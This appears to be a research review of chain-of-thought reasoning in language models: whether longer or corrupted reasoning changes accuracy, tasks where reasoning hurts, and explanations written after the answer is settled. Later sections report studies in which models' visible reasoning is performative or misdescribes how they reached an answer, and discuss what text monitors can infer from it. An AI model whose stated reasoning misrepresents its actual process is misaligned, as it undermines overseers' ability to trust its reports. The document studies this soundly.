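Longer reasoning isn't generally more accurate. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong answers were longer than right ones for nearly all the models it tested. This is weak evidence of what length itself does, because models may write more when a problem is hard or when they have already gone astray. *Re²* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were given the opening of one of their own incorrect answers and had to continue from there. For most of these answers, the first 20% was enough to reduce accuracy significantly, and longer excerpts reduced it further.

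Wang and Reid removed much of this problem by comparing answers that followed the same plan. They had 25 models answer each question many times, then paired a shorter answer with one at least 1.5 times as long. They used a pair only if a language model, which saw the reasoning with its numbers hidden, judged that both answers took the same approach. The difference in length arose naturally, without editing.

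On MATH-500, longer answers from 13 independently trained reasoning models were 0.5 points less accurate on average (95% interval from −1.0 to about zero), so length made no useful difference. For five models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model, longer answers were 1.9 points more accurate. Other developers' models with the same base and training recipe showed no such benefit, so it appears specific to DeepSeek's versions.

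The results for models not trained to reason are less settled. On GSM8K, longer answers were 7.9 points more accurate for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 4.6 points more accurate for a very small Qwen model. On MATH-500, the average difference for five such models was +0.4 points with the original judge and −2.4 with Claude Opus 4.8. Wang and Reid say that changing the judge only made their findings clearer, which is true of the reasoning models but not of this group.

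A model also labeled what the extra text did, without knowing which answer was correct. Restating and elaborating were no more common when the longer answer won than when it lost. Checking was more common when it won, both in DeepSeek's models and in the independently trained ones. In DeepSeek's models, substituting a result back into the problem to test it was also more common when the longer answer won. This suggests that extra text helps when it checks the work, but it's only a correlation, and a model may be more likely to check an answer that is already easy to verify.

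Both answers in each pair contain enough reasoning, and the longer one contains more. The shorter answer already includes the plan and its main results, so finding no effect of length doesn't mean the plan and results are unnecessary. In a related test, Wang and Reid compressed models' reasoning from about 300 words to about 27 while keeping the calculations, and found no detectable loss of accuracy.

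### Rewriting the same calculation

Wang and Reid also rewrote reasoning in terse and wordy versions that contained the same calculation. In one problem, someone has 6 toys, buys 8, gives away 5 and then doubles what remains. The terse version is just three equations, while the wordy version describes each event in a sentence. Wang and Reid gave four models the question and one of these versions with its numbers hidden, then had them complete the phrase "The answer is".

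The wordy version usually helped by 1 to 4 points, but the size and even the direction of the effect depended on how the researchers checked that a rewrite was equivalent to the original. One checker was a statistical program that analysed the calculations, and the other was a language model. The table shows how much more accurate models were with wordy rewrites than with terse ones on GSM8K, in percentage points:

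| Model | Program as checker | Language model as checker |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | +6.9 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | +5.3 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | +2.1 | −1.9 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | +3.1 | 0.0 |

For the 30-billion-parameter model, both results were statistically significant but in opposite directions. The program rejected far more wordy rewrites than terse ones, while the language model accepted wordy ones more readily, so the two checkers left different samples. When Wang and Reid used only rewrites that both accepted, the effects roughly halved and none clearly reversed. Wordy rewrites did better under at least one checker in 25 of 32 combinations of model and test, though that is a generous standard. Where both checkers applied, they agreed on a positive effect in 12 of 20 combinations.

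In a harsher test, the researchers replaced every number with a placeholder, and the advantage of wordy rewrites roughly tripled. An equation without its numbers gives the model almost no information, but a sentence still indicates that someone gave toys away, and the model can take the amount from the question. Like LaMDA's trouble with bare equations, this suggests that words help a model get from a story to the right calculation. The size of the increase means little, though, because the main test also hid numbers and the harsher one made the models' answers more random, so it is hard to tell what caused it. Wang and Reid treat the harsher test as a stress test, not an estimate of the usual effect.

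Wang and Reid tested filler in a separate experiment, with the numbers visible. They converted correct GSM8K solutions into reasoning of different lengths, removed the final calculation, and gave the rest to six models. Terse reasoning, averaging 19 words, raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over a direct answer. Padding it to about 119 words with fluent but irrelevant text changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Genuine reasoning of about 139 words beat the padded version on every model, by 2 to 25 points. Wang and Reid's conclusion that filler recovered none of the benefit is slightly too strong, because Mistral gained 4.9 points, but the content mattered far more than the padding.

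This doesn't contradict the gains from dots in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Those models are much larger, had seen examples with filler, and had to do the whole calculation themselves. The models in Wang and Reid's experiment already had most of the solution, so there was little left to compute.

### Cutting and corrupting the model's reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues popularised tests that damage a model's own reasoning. They cut the reasoning off partway, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it or replaced it with dots, then checked how the answers changed. Dots gave no benefit, while cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes could reduce accuracy, which suggests that at least some of the content affected the answers.

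Wang and Reid found the same when they put one wrong step into the correct solutions. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 5 to 20 points. On StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, models did 9 to 34 points worse with the corrupted reasoning than with no reasoning, so the text was affecting their answers.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that a corruption test can easily make the wrong part of the text look important. Garcia gave a small Qwen model complete solutions to GSM8K problems, which usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24," and corrupted a third of each. The model scored 97% with intact solutions and about the same when the first or middle third was wrong, but only 21% when the last third was wrong. This would appear to show that the last steps matter most, but the last third usually includes the answer line too.

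Garcia then removed the answer line and kept the rest of the solution. Corrupting the last third now lowered accuracy from 96% to 92%, a loss of 4 points instead of 76, which shows that the model had mostly been copying the answer line. On MATH problems, corrupting the end of the solution reduced a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 69% to 6% with the answer present, but only from 54% to 51% without it.

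In another experiment, Garcia varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. These are the percentages of problems that two Qwen models answered correctly:

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | Right | 95 | 99 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 35 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 5 |

Bad reasoning did almost no harm when the last line was correct. Good reasoning helped somewhat when the last line was wrong, but the models still repeated the wrong answer most of the time. Larger models were much harder to mislead. In a similar test, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model repeated the wrong answer 30% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did so only 1% of the time.

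Removing the answer line can itself cause errors. When Garcia replaced it with a sentence about verifying the computation, one Qwen model gave 94 of 100 answers with the wrong sign. The smallest Qwen model's results are easier to interpret because its accuracy stayed high after the change.

Models can still depend on intermediate steps. Garcia also wrote 60 problems whose solutions extract the important quantities at the start and never state the answer. Corrupting the first third of these solutions reduced the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third reduced it to 70%. The model depended on whichever part held information it couldn't easily recover elsewhere. Corrupting part of a GSM8K solution may have done so little harm once the answer line was gone because the question and the intact steps often contain enough information to recover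 what was lost.

Most of these tests examine how a model reads a solution it is given. In normal use, the model has to write the answer line itself, and it may need the earlier steps to do so, even if it would ignore them once that line is written. A corruption test can therefore miss how a step helped the model produce the answer. To limit this problem, Garcia recommends checking how well the model does from the question alone, noting where the text states the answer, and corrupting every part of the reasoning instead of just one.

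### What remains of each account

For school mathematics, once the model is writing steps, their content explains most of the gain. Nineteen words of real reasoning helped far more than a hundred words of padding. Wang argues that to show that the visible text causes the gain, an experiment must change the text's content while holding the amount of computation fixed. The comparison between padding and real reasoning of similar length comes close to that, but it used reasoning that the researchers supplied, so it is less direct evidence about reasoning that a model writes itself.

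The cueing account explains why the model writes useful steps, but how much it explains depends on what the model already knows. A model that can do arithmetic needs little more than the format from its examples, so invalid logic in them reduces its performance only slightly. When the examples have to convey the rule, as in the sports task, their content matters a great deal. Current reasoning models write steps without being prompted to, so cueing helps them less on familiar problems.

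Extra computation alone can help a large model with short problems, but the gain varies with the task and the model. Filler added only 3 to 8 points when models had to add two recalled facts, but 18 to 30 points on the linked equations, even though those have several dependent steps. The equations were short enough for DeepSeek V3 to solve almost twice as many with filler as without, and a reader would see only the filler. When the chain of dependent steps is long enough, filler can't replace written intermediate results. On the sequences of moves, for example, models with filler did no better than guessing.

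## Tasks on which explaining makes answers worse

Explaining helps students on average, but people do worse on some tasks when they put their thoughts into words. In 2024 researchers gave language models six tasks of this kind, and written reasoning made the models clearly worse at three of them. These losses help distinguish the four accounts of why explaining improves performance, because not all of them can also explain a loss.

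### Describing a face

In *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a simulated bank robbery. Some later described the robber, while others listed US states and their capitals. Those who gave a description were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick the robber out of a lineup. Psychologists call this effect *verbal overshadowing*.

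The effect has replicated, but its size depends heavily on timing. For *Registered Replication Report* (2014), laboratories repeated the experiment in two versions. People who described the robber right after the video were 4 percentage points less likely to choose correctly than the control group. When they described him 20 minutes later, the difference was 16 points. The delayed version matched the original timing, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). *Why Do Words Hurt* cites a meta-analysis in which the average effect across all kinds of design was small, at 0.12 on a scale close to that of a correlation.

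Psychologists first assumed that the description became a second, verbal memory that interfered with the visual one. Schooler (2002), in *Verbalization produces a transfer inappropriate processing shift*, argued that this couldn't explain all the results, because the quality of a description often has little to do with how well the person later recognises the face, and describing one thing can interfere with memory for another. Schooler proposed that putting things into words shifts people towards a general way of processing that is poorly suited to recognition.

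### Hidden grammars and rules with exceptions

In artificial grammar learning, people study strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judge whether new strings follow them. Suppose every string starts with V. The letter after a V, X or P is always X or T, and the letter after a T is either P or a final S. VXTS and VTPXTS follow these rules, but VXPS doesn't, because P can't follow X.

People can learn to tell such strings apart without being able to say how. In a 1993 experiment by Fallshore and Schooler, people did worse when the researchers prompted them to verbalise. The wider evidence is mixed. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) note in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* that only some studies find harm from telling people to look for rules.

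The evidence is more direct for rules with exceptions. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, had 240 people learn which of ten imaginary vehicles were called "Dax" and which "Kez". Each vehicle had its own colour, so people could memorise which colours were Daxes. They could also use a pattern, because Daxes suited cold climates and Kezes warm ones. The pattern always held for half the participants. For the other half, the researchers swapped the climate features of two vehicles on every pass through the list, so the pattern was wrong for two in ten.

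After each guess, people learned the right answer and had seven seconds to study the vehicle. During that time, one group explained aloud why the vehicle might belong to its category, and the other said whatever came to mind. Both groups talked, so the comparison separates the effect of explaining from that of speaking. Participants continued until they got all ten vehicles right in one pass or had completed 15 passes.

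When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of the explainers never completed a pass without a mistake, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. The explainers were slightly faster when the pattern was reliable, but the difference could have been due to chance.

People who explained also learned different things. They were better at classifying a single climate feature and worse at classifying a single colour. If explaining only made people pay more attention, they should have improved at both. The prompt didn't mention patterns. It asked about one particular vehicle, which could have drawn attention to that vehicle's peculiarities instead. Williams and colleagues conclude that asking "why?" leads people to look for a broad pattern that covers the case. They couldn't check this against what people said, because a computer error destroyed nearly all the recordings.

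In a second experiment, 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. The control group expected to explain each person's behaviour later, so both groups had reason to think an explanation existed. Everyone made five passes through the ten individuals, with the same study time. Explaining made no difference when age and personality predicted giving perfectly, but led to more mistakes when each pattern had two exceptions. The extra mistakes were clearest on the exceptions and persisted to the last pass, even though people had seen the right answers four times.

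### The same tasks for models

Liu and colleagues adapted six tasks used with humans to test models from 2024. For the grammar task, they generated 100 random grammars and tested 44 new strings for each, for a total of 4,400 problems. In each problem, the model saw 15 valid strings and had to say whether a new string fit the same grammar. Half the test strings were valid, and the researchers made the rest by changing one letter in a valid string, such as VXPS from VXTS.

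The face task had 500 problems with artificially generated portraits. The model saw one face and had to find the same person among five other portraits. All six faces in a problem matched on seven attributes, such as age group and hair colour.

This table gives results for the better-known models. Guessing would score 50% on the grammar task and 20% on the face task.

| Task | Model | Direct (%) | With steps (%) | Gain |
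|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 | −23.1 |
| Grammar | Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 | −8.0 |
| Grammar | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 | +1.8 |
| Grammar | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 65.9 | 57.1 | −8.8 |
| Faces | GPT-4o | 64.0 | 51.2 | −12.8 |
| Faces | Claude 3 Opus | 44.0 | 29.6 | −14.4 |
| Faces | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8 | 94.8 | −3.0 |
| Faces | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0 | 54.6 | −11.4 |

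The most quoted result is that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored 57.7% on 440 of the grammar problems, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% on the same problems when answering directly. That 36.3-point gap is between two different models, because the researchers couldn't switch off o1-preview's reasoning. Comparing GPT-4o with and without reasoning isolates the effect of reasoning better, and still shows a large drop in accuracy. GPT-4o was also unusually good at the task without reasoning. The other models' scores without reasoning were much closer to chance, so they had less room to fall.

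The face task matches the human experiment less closely, because people had to remember a face they had seen earlier, while the models had both the face and the candidates in their input. The task was also designed to make verbal descriptions less useful, since a description of the seven attributes would fit every candidate equally well. However, models also did worse with reasoning in an easier version where the candidates could differ on these attributes.

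The third task was based on the vehicle experiment. The model had to categorize the vehicles in 240 lists of ten. One feature predicted a vehicle's category 80% of the time, and each vehicle had a unique licence plate. The model went through each list up to 15 times, and its input included all its earlier guesses and the correct answers. It could get a perfect score the second time through just by looking up each plate.

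Models did roughly that when they answered directly. GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average, but 12.5 when it reasoned before each guess, an increase of 331%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 2.3 to 6.4 and Claude 3 Opus from 2.4 to 5.5. With reasoning, GPT-4o levelled off at about eight vehicles out of ten, the number that fit the general pattern. When the researchers explicitly told the model to match licence plates, the harm from reasoning disappeared.

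### Three tasks where the parallel failed

People get worse at noticing that two statements contradict each other, such as "If A then always B" and "A, but not B", if they first try to explain how both could be true. But reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of these problems from 53.2% to 93.9%, and Llama 3.1's from 55.6% to 81.6%. Liu and colleagues point out that the human participants had no training in logic, while models are trained on a great deal of it. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus still lost 4 to 5 points with reasoning on the same set, so prior knowledge didn't prevent a drop in every model.

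Another task is to work out how much water a cup needs so that it would spill at the same angle as a cup of a different shape. People do better if they imagine tilting the cups than if they reason in words. Five models scored between 31% and 42% on four-option multiple-choice questions, with or without reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that models lack the motor experience that makes imagining useful, so reasoning in words doesn't displace a better method. But the test had only 100 problems, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

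The last task is to choose the best of four apartments. People who read 48 statements about the apartments, for four seconds each, chose worse after deliberating than after being distracted. The models were given far more statements but could look back at all of them, so they could add up the advantages and disadvantages. Reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 10 to 14 points, depending on how close the options were. Reasoning made little difference to GPT-4o except when the best apartment was clearly better than the others. Llama 3.1's accuracy fell sharply, mostly because it often failed to give an answer after reasoning.

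The human results predicted the direction of the effect on three of the six tasks. Liu and colleagues argue that this is much better than picking tasks at random. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 comparisons from the 378 in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, and none had as large an average loss as all 50 of their own comparisons. This test treats the 50 comparisons as independent, but they come from only six tasks and many of the same models, so it makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

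The explanations for the failures are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them, for example by giving a model limited memory in the apartment task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to the tasks could also explain the mismatch. Tasks on which thinking makes people do worse are therefore a good place to look for tasks where reasoning hurts models, but predicting the effect on a particular model also requires knowing whether it has the limitation that caused the human result.

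### Newer models

All these results come from models several generations old, and no one appears to have published a rerun of the six tasks on current reasoning models. The closest follow-up is *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), which had models infer the hidden rules of four games. Most models did well on the ordinary rules, but models trained to reason did consistently worse than the others on unusual rules. This resembles the vehicle result, though it compares different models.

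Studies from 2026 cover other tasks. They mostly compare a model with its reasoning mode on and off, and find smaller, less consistent losses.

*SyntaxBench* tested whether Qwen3.6, with 27 billion parameters, could recognise palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. Reasoning raised accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt had no examples, but lowered it from 89.9% to 81.9% with one example and from 95.2% to 88.6% with four. With four examples, reasoning lowered accuracy on real palindromes from 91% to 77%, while accuracy on other strings stayed at nearly 100%. A palindrome is easy to check letter by letter, so the task itself doesn't seem hard to reason through in words. Reasoning helped only when there were no examples, which suggests that the examples interfered with it, but the experiment doesn't show how.

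Tang (2026) wrote 100 commonsense questions for *BrainBench*, such as whether to walk or sail to a nearby dock to get a boat repaired. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. Tang emphasises that it also lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 26.7 points on questions about simple physics and Claude's by 20 points on questions with ambiguous wording. These losses are easy to overread because each category has only five questions. Tang says each question was run ten times but also reports 300 answers per model, which implies three runs. The percentages fit three runs, so the 26.7-point loss would be four answers out of 15.

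Questions about what other people believe give the most varied results. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested nine models on three benchmarks. Reasoning models did better than comparable non-reasoning models on one benchmark and worse on another. Results were mixed on the third, HiToM, which has questions with up to four layers of belief, such as what Ann thinks Ben thinks Carla believes. However, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 on HiToM fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 69.3% at the highest.

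Gong and colleagues attribute such losses to too much thinking, but some models may have reached the output limit before they finished. Where possible, the researchers limited output to 2,048 tokens, or around 8,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM clustered between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, about where the limit would cut them off. When the researchers stopped an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made it answer, accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. Accuracy could have risen because long reasoning had misled the model or because the model had previously failed to finish.

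A moderate amount of reasoning did help on HiToM. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason by default, rose from 66.5% to 72.3% when it was asked to think step by step. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026) required models to act on what others knew instead of answering questions about it. Models that reasoned did better overall, especially when the right move was to keep information to themselves.

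Reasoning also did no clear harm on the closest recent counterpart to the face task, which tests judgments about the symmetry of silhouettes. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that reasoning lowered the average accuracy of 12 models on this task by 2.9 points, but the 95% interval (−6.3 to +0.5) includes zero, so the drop could be due to chance. Reasoning raised accuracy on three other yes-or-no tasks, though one of those gains could also be due to chance.

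### What could cause a loss

The computation account on its own doesn't predict the losses on the grammar and vehicle tasks, since extra tokens should at worst be useless. The post-hoc account doesn't predict them either, because an explanation produced after the answer is settled can't make the answer worse.

The content account can explain a loss if the model writes down something misleading and then uses it. After reading 15 strings from the example grammar, a model might write that valid strings start with V and end with S. That is true, but the invalid string VXPS also fits this description. A model that answers directly could instead compare the new string with all the examples at once and use regularities it would never have put into words.

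On the cueing account, the harm comes from the method that a request to reason leads the model to use. The vehicle task supports this account, because reasoning no longer hurt accuracy once the prompt told the model to match licence plates. Without that instruction, the request seems to have led the model to look for a general rule, much as the question "why?" did with people. Both accounts can apply here, because a model that starts looking for a rule will probably write one down and then follow it. Schooler's two explanations of verbal overshadowing differ in a similar way, since one attributes the harm to the description itself and the other to the kind of processing it triggers.

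Some researchers give a simpler reason, which is that every step is another chance to make a mistake. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested models on puzzles that require a sequence of exact moves. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 moves and 34% of those that needed 30. Guo and colleagues propose that the risk of error also grows along the way, as the model finds it harder to attend to the relevant earlier steps. Their fitted values imply a risk at step *d* of about

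0.02 + 0.001*d*,

so the chance of getting through *m* steps without an error is at most

exp(−0.02*m* − 0.001*m*(*m* + 1)/2).

For 30 steps, the formula gives 34%, whereas a constant risk of 2% per step would give 55%. The formula matches GPT-4o's results partly because the researchers fitted it to them.

Accumulating errors can explain why reasoning fails on long problems, but explaining makes answers worse only if the model would do better by answering directly. Guo and colleagues mainly compare written reasoning with models that can run a program. Those models solved 76–94% of the puzzles, which is a good reason to use a program but doesn't show that answering directly would have worked better than written reasoning.

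Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to correct itself. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that on tasks that benefit from step-by-step calculation, reasoning models recovered from detected errors two to three times as often as models without long reasoning. On LogiQA2, which the paper classes as a pattern-matching task, the reasoning models recovered less often and were less accurate overall. Wang and Reid's comparison of answers with the same plan suggests that length alone does little harm on ordinary mathematics.

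Accumulating errors could reasonably explain o3's losses on nested beliefs, if the output limit didn't cause them. They explain the vehicle task poorly, because random errors would affect all ten vehicles, whereas GPT-4o leveled off at the eight that followed the pattern.

The cause is harder to determine for the grammar task, because a long chain of reasoning could mislead the model or make it harder to attend to the 15 examples. Replacing the reasoning with irrelevant text of the same length could show which. If accuracy stayed near 87.5%, the cause would be the content or the method, and if it fell towards 64.4%, the cause would be the length.

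## Explanations written after the answer is settled

People who use language models often want the answer first and the reasons afterwards. If a model writes from left to right, an explanation written after the answer can't improve it. An explanation written first may not affect the answer either. If the post-hoc account is right, some answers are already settled before the model writes the explanation, and researchers can now look for those answers inside the model.

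### Before or after the answer

In 2022, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported that explanations placed after the answers in worked examples could improve a model's answers to new questions. These explanations come too late to affect the answers they follow, but the model reads them before it reaches the new question.

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, compared the two positions on three tests of 250 questions each. In the simplest test, a model reads invented facts, such as that Mary hangs out with Danielle and that Danielle is a student, and has to say who hangs out with a student. The other tests use Wikipedia passages mixed with misleading ones, and pairs of sentences where one may follow from the other, contradict it or do neither. The table shows accuracy (%) for two versions of GPT-3:

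| Test | Model | Examples with answers only | Explanation after answer | Explanation before answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | text-davinci-002 | 72.0 | 81.1 | 86.9 |
| Wikipedia passages | text-davinci-002 | 77.7 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Sentence pairs | text-davinci-002 | 69.1 | 69.4 | 75.6 |
| Invented facts | InstructGPT | 54.8 | 53.6 | 58.5 |
| Wikipedia passages | InstructGPT | 53.2 | 51.5 | 58.2 |
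| Sentence pairs | InstructGPT | 56.8 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Explanations placed after the answers raised text-davinci-002's accuracy by 9.1 points on the invented facts but made almost no difference on the other two tests. They probably helped by showing the model that it had to link two facts. Wei and colleagues found no such benefit on grade-school mathematics, where a new problem needs arithmetic that the examples can't supply.

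The examples contain the same explanations in both of the last two columns, so comparing these columns separates the effect of writing explanations from the effect of reading them. Writing the explanation first raised text-davinci-002's score by another 5 to 6 points on every test, but lowered InstructGPT's by 17.6 points on the sentence pairs. Each figure is an average over only three to five random sets of examples, and some results varied a lot between sets, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

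In a newer experiment, accuracy depended heavily on which model wrote the explanations. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl et al., 2026) gave four models six worked examples and tested them on several tasks. On a sarcasm recognition test, average accuracy was 58.7% without explanations, 80.1% with explanations written by GPT-4o-mini, and 55.6% when each model wrote its own. The prompts also told the models to explain their answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reading an explanation.

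### Models that don't write from left to right

Answering before reasoning can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, hid statements such as "The secret key X is 7" in a long passage and asked for the value of a formula such as (X + Y) × Z. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was right 91.8% of the time when it reasoned first and 29.4% when it had to answer before giving its reasoning.

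They also tested masked diffusion models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, in any order. Such a model can work out the reasoning first even if the answer comes first on the page. Putting the answer first lowered the accuracy of LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, only from 69.0% to 57.3%. When they made LLaDA fill in the blanks from left to right, putting the answer first lowered its accuracy from 64.0% to 47.2%. The larger drop suggests that the order of filling in the blanks matters, though it explains only part of the difference between LLaDA and Qwen.

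Diffusion models can also settle on an answer before they write the reasoning that appears above it. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, found this in 73.9% of LLaDA's responses to MATH-500 problems when the model had 512 blanks to fill. Accuracy rose by 8.1 points when they restricted the model to filling blanks near the leftmost remaining one.

That restriction changes the order of the whole text, so Yeom and colleagues also delayed the answer alone. They turned arithmetic problems into multiple-choice questions, reserved one blank for the letter of the answer, and kept the model from filling it until about halfway through generation. For comparison, they delayed a single word of the reasoning for as long. LLaDA scored 90.0% with the answer delayed and 87.5% with the other word delayed. Another diffusion model, Dream, scored 69.7% and 55.8%. Reasoning can therefore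 improve an answer that isn't settled yet, but a reader can't tell from the finished text whether the answer was settled before the reasoning was written.

### Reasons given afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When people explain a judgment, they instead rely on theories about what would plausibly cause it.

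In their best-known experiment, shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. According to *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, a popular account of the research, shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason.

The main objection is that this asks too much of introspection. Each shopper chose only once, and the effect of position is visible only across many shoppers' choices. A shopper who said that a pair felt softer may have reported the feeling accurately without knowing that position had influenced it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptical readings of the experiment misidentify what people should be able to introspect. Other critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes people can't report. A reanalysis of one related study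 found that people did have some access to their own mental processes.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 + 59. One group of internal components approximated the sum, while another computed that its last digit was 5 from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

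The model described a correct way to add, but it didn't reach 95 that way. It probably learned to describe addition from text people wrote, and separately learned to add in a single pass. This is one sum in one small model, so we can't infer from it how often models misdescribe their own methods. A model that wrote out the carrying before it answered might have used the method it described.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that an explanation requested after an answer is just more output, and can't describe the process behind the answer if the model has no information about that process. This is a good reason not to treat such an explanation as a report of how the model reached its answer. But the title's conclusion is too strong, because within one conversation a transformer can attend to the internal states it computed while producing the answer.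 Those states may carry some of the information an accurate report would need, though ordinary training doesn't ensure that the model uses it.

### Answers that appear before the text gives them

When a model reasons before answering, researchers can test whether it settled on its answer early. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They used four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science.

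At many points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's final answer, whether or not it was correct, in three ways:

- A probe, which is a small program trained to read the model's internal activations, predicted the answer from the activations so far.
- The researchers cut the reasoning off and made the model answer immediately, as in a forced baseline.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer it pointed to, or said that it was too early to tell.

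On MMLU, the probe and the interrupted model usually gave the right answer from the start, long before the monitor could infer the answer from the text. One question asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence in option B was over 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change.

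Boppana and colleagues call this kind of text performative, and measure it by comparing how fast the probe's and the monitor's predictions improve over the course of a response. If the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% while the monitor's rises from 30% to 90%, the increases are 0.15 and 0.60, so the performativity rate is about 0.45. The researchers calculate the difference in slope at intervals of 5% of the response and average the results.

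| Model | Questions | Probe against monitor | Interrupted model against monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's results fit a simple account in which the model has the answers to easy questions before it starts writing and works out the answers to hard ones as it writes. GPT-OSS's results fit less well because its rate on hard questions is about half its rate on easy ones, rather than close to zero. GPT-OSS's responses also had fewer steps, which makes the slopes less certain.

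The rate compares the probe's slope with the monitor's, so it would be zero if the probe stayed 20 points ahead throughout. A rate of 0.012 therefore doesn't mean that 1.2% of the reasoning was performative, or that the text revealed everything the probe could detect. The researchers trained the probes only on MMLU, and the probes were less accurate on GPQA-Diamond. That can't explain the whole contrast, because interrupting the model gave similar results without a probe.

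The same question can be easy for one model and hard for another. On MMLU, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the reasoning, while the probe for the full 671-billion-parameter model was accurate almost immediately.

### Stopping early and changing course

A model that has settled on its answer could stop writing. Boppana and colleagues simulated this by ending R1's reasoning once the probe was confident enough and using the probe's answer. On MMLU, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The paper's headline savings, up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, are harder to interpret because it doesn't report exact accuracies for them.

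R1 needed some written reasoning for the hard questions in GPQA-Diamond, but even there, the second half of that reasoning added little accuracy on average.

The researchers also had Gemini mark the places where a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. If such moments were only for show, they should be as common when the model was confident all along as when it was not. In 215 of R1's 522 responses on MMLU, the probe was at least 90% confident from the first step to the last. These responses contained 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the others.

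Changes of course seem to reflect real uncertainty, but Boppana and colleagues overstate the link when they write that these changes occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence. They still occurred in confident responses, at about half the rate, and GPT-OSS showed a similar difference. They also didn't reliably come just before or after a shift in the probe's confidence, so a monitor can't treat "wait, let me reconsider" as evidence that the model's internal answer has just changed.

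### Decoding and steering an early answer

A probe can show that an answer is present without showing that the model uses it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried to test both. They asked five models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a statement about sport was plausible, and whether a conclusion followed from some premises.

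The researchers recorded each model's activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", before the model had written anything. For each task, they averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for "no". Activations further along the resulting direction predict a "yes". They scored these predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" ranks above a randomly chosen "no", which is 0.5 for guessing.

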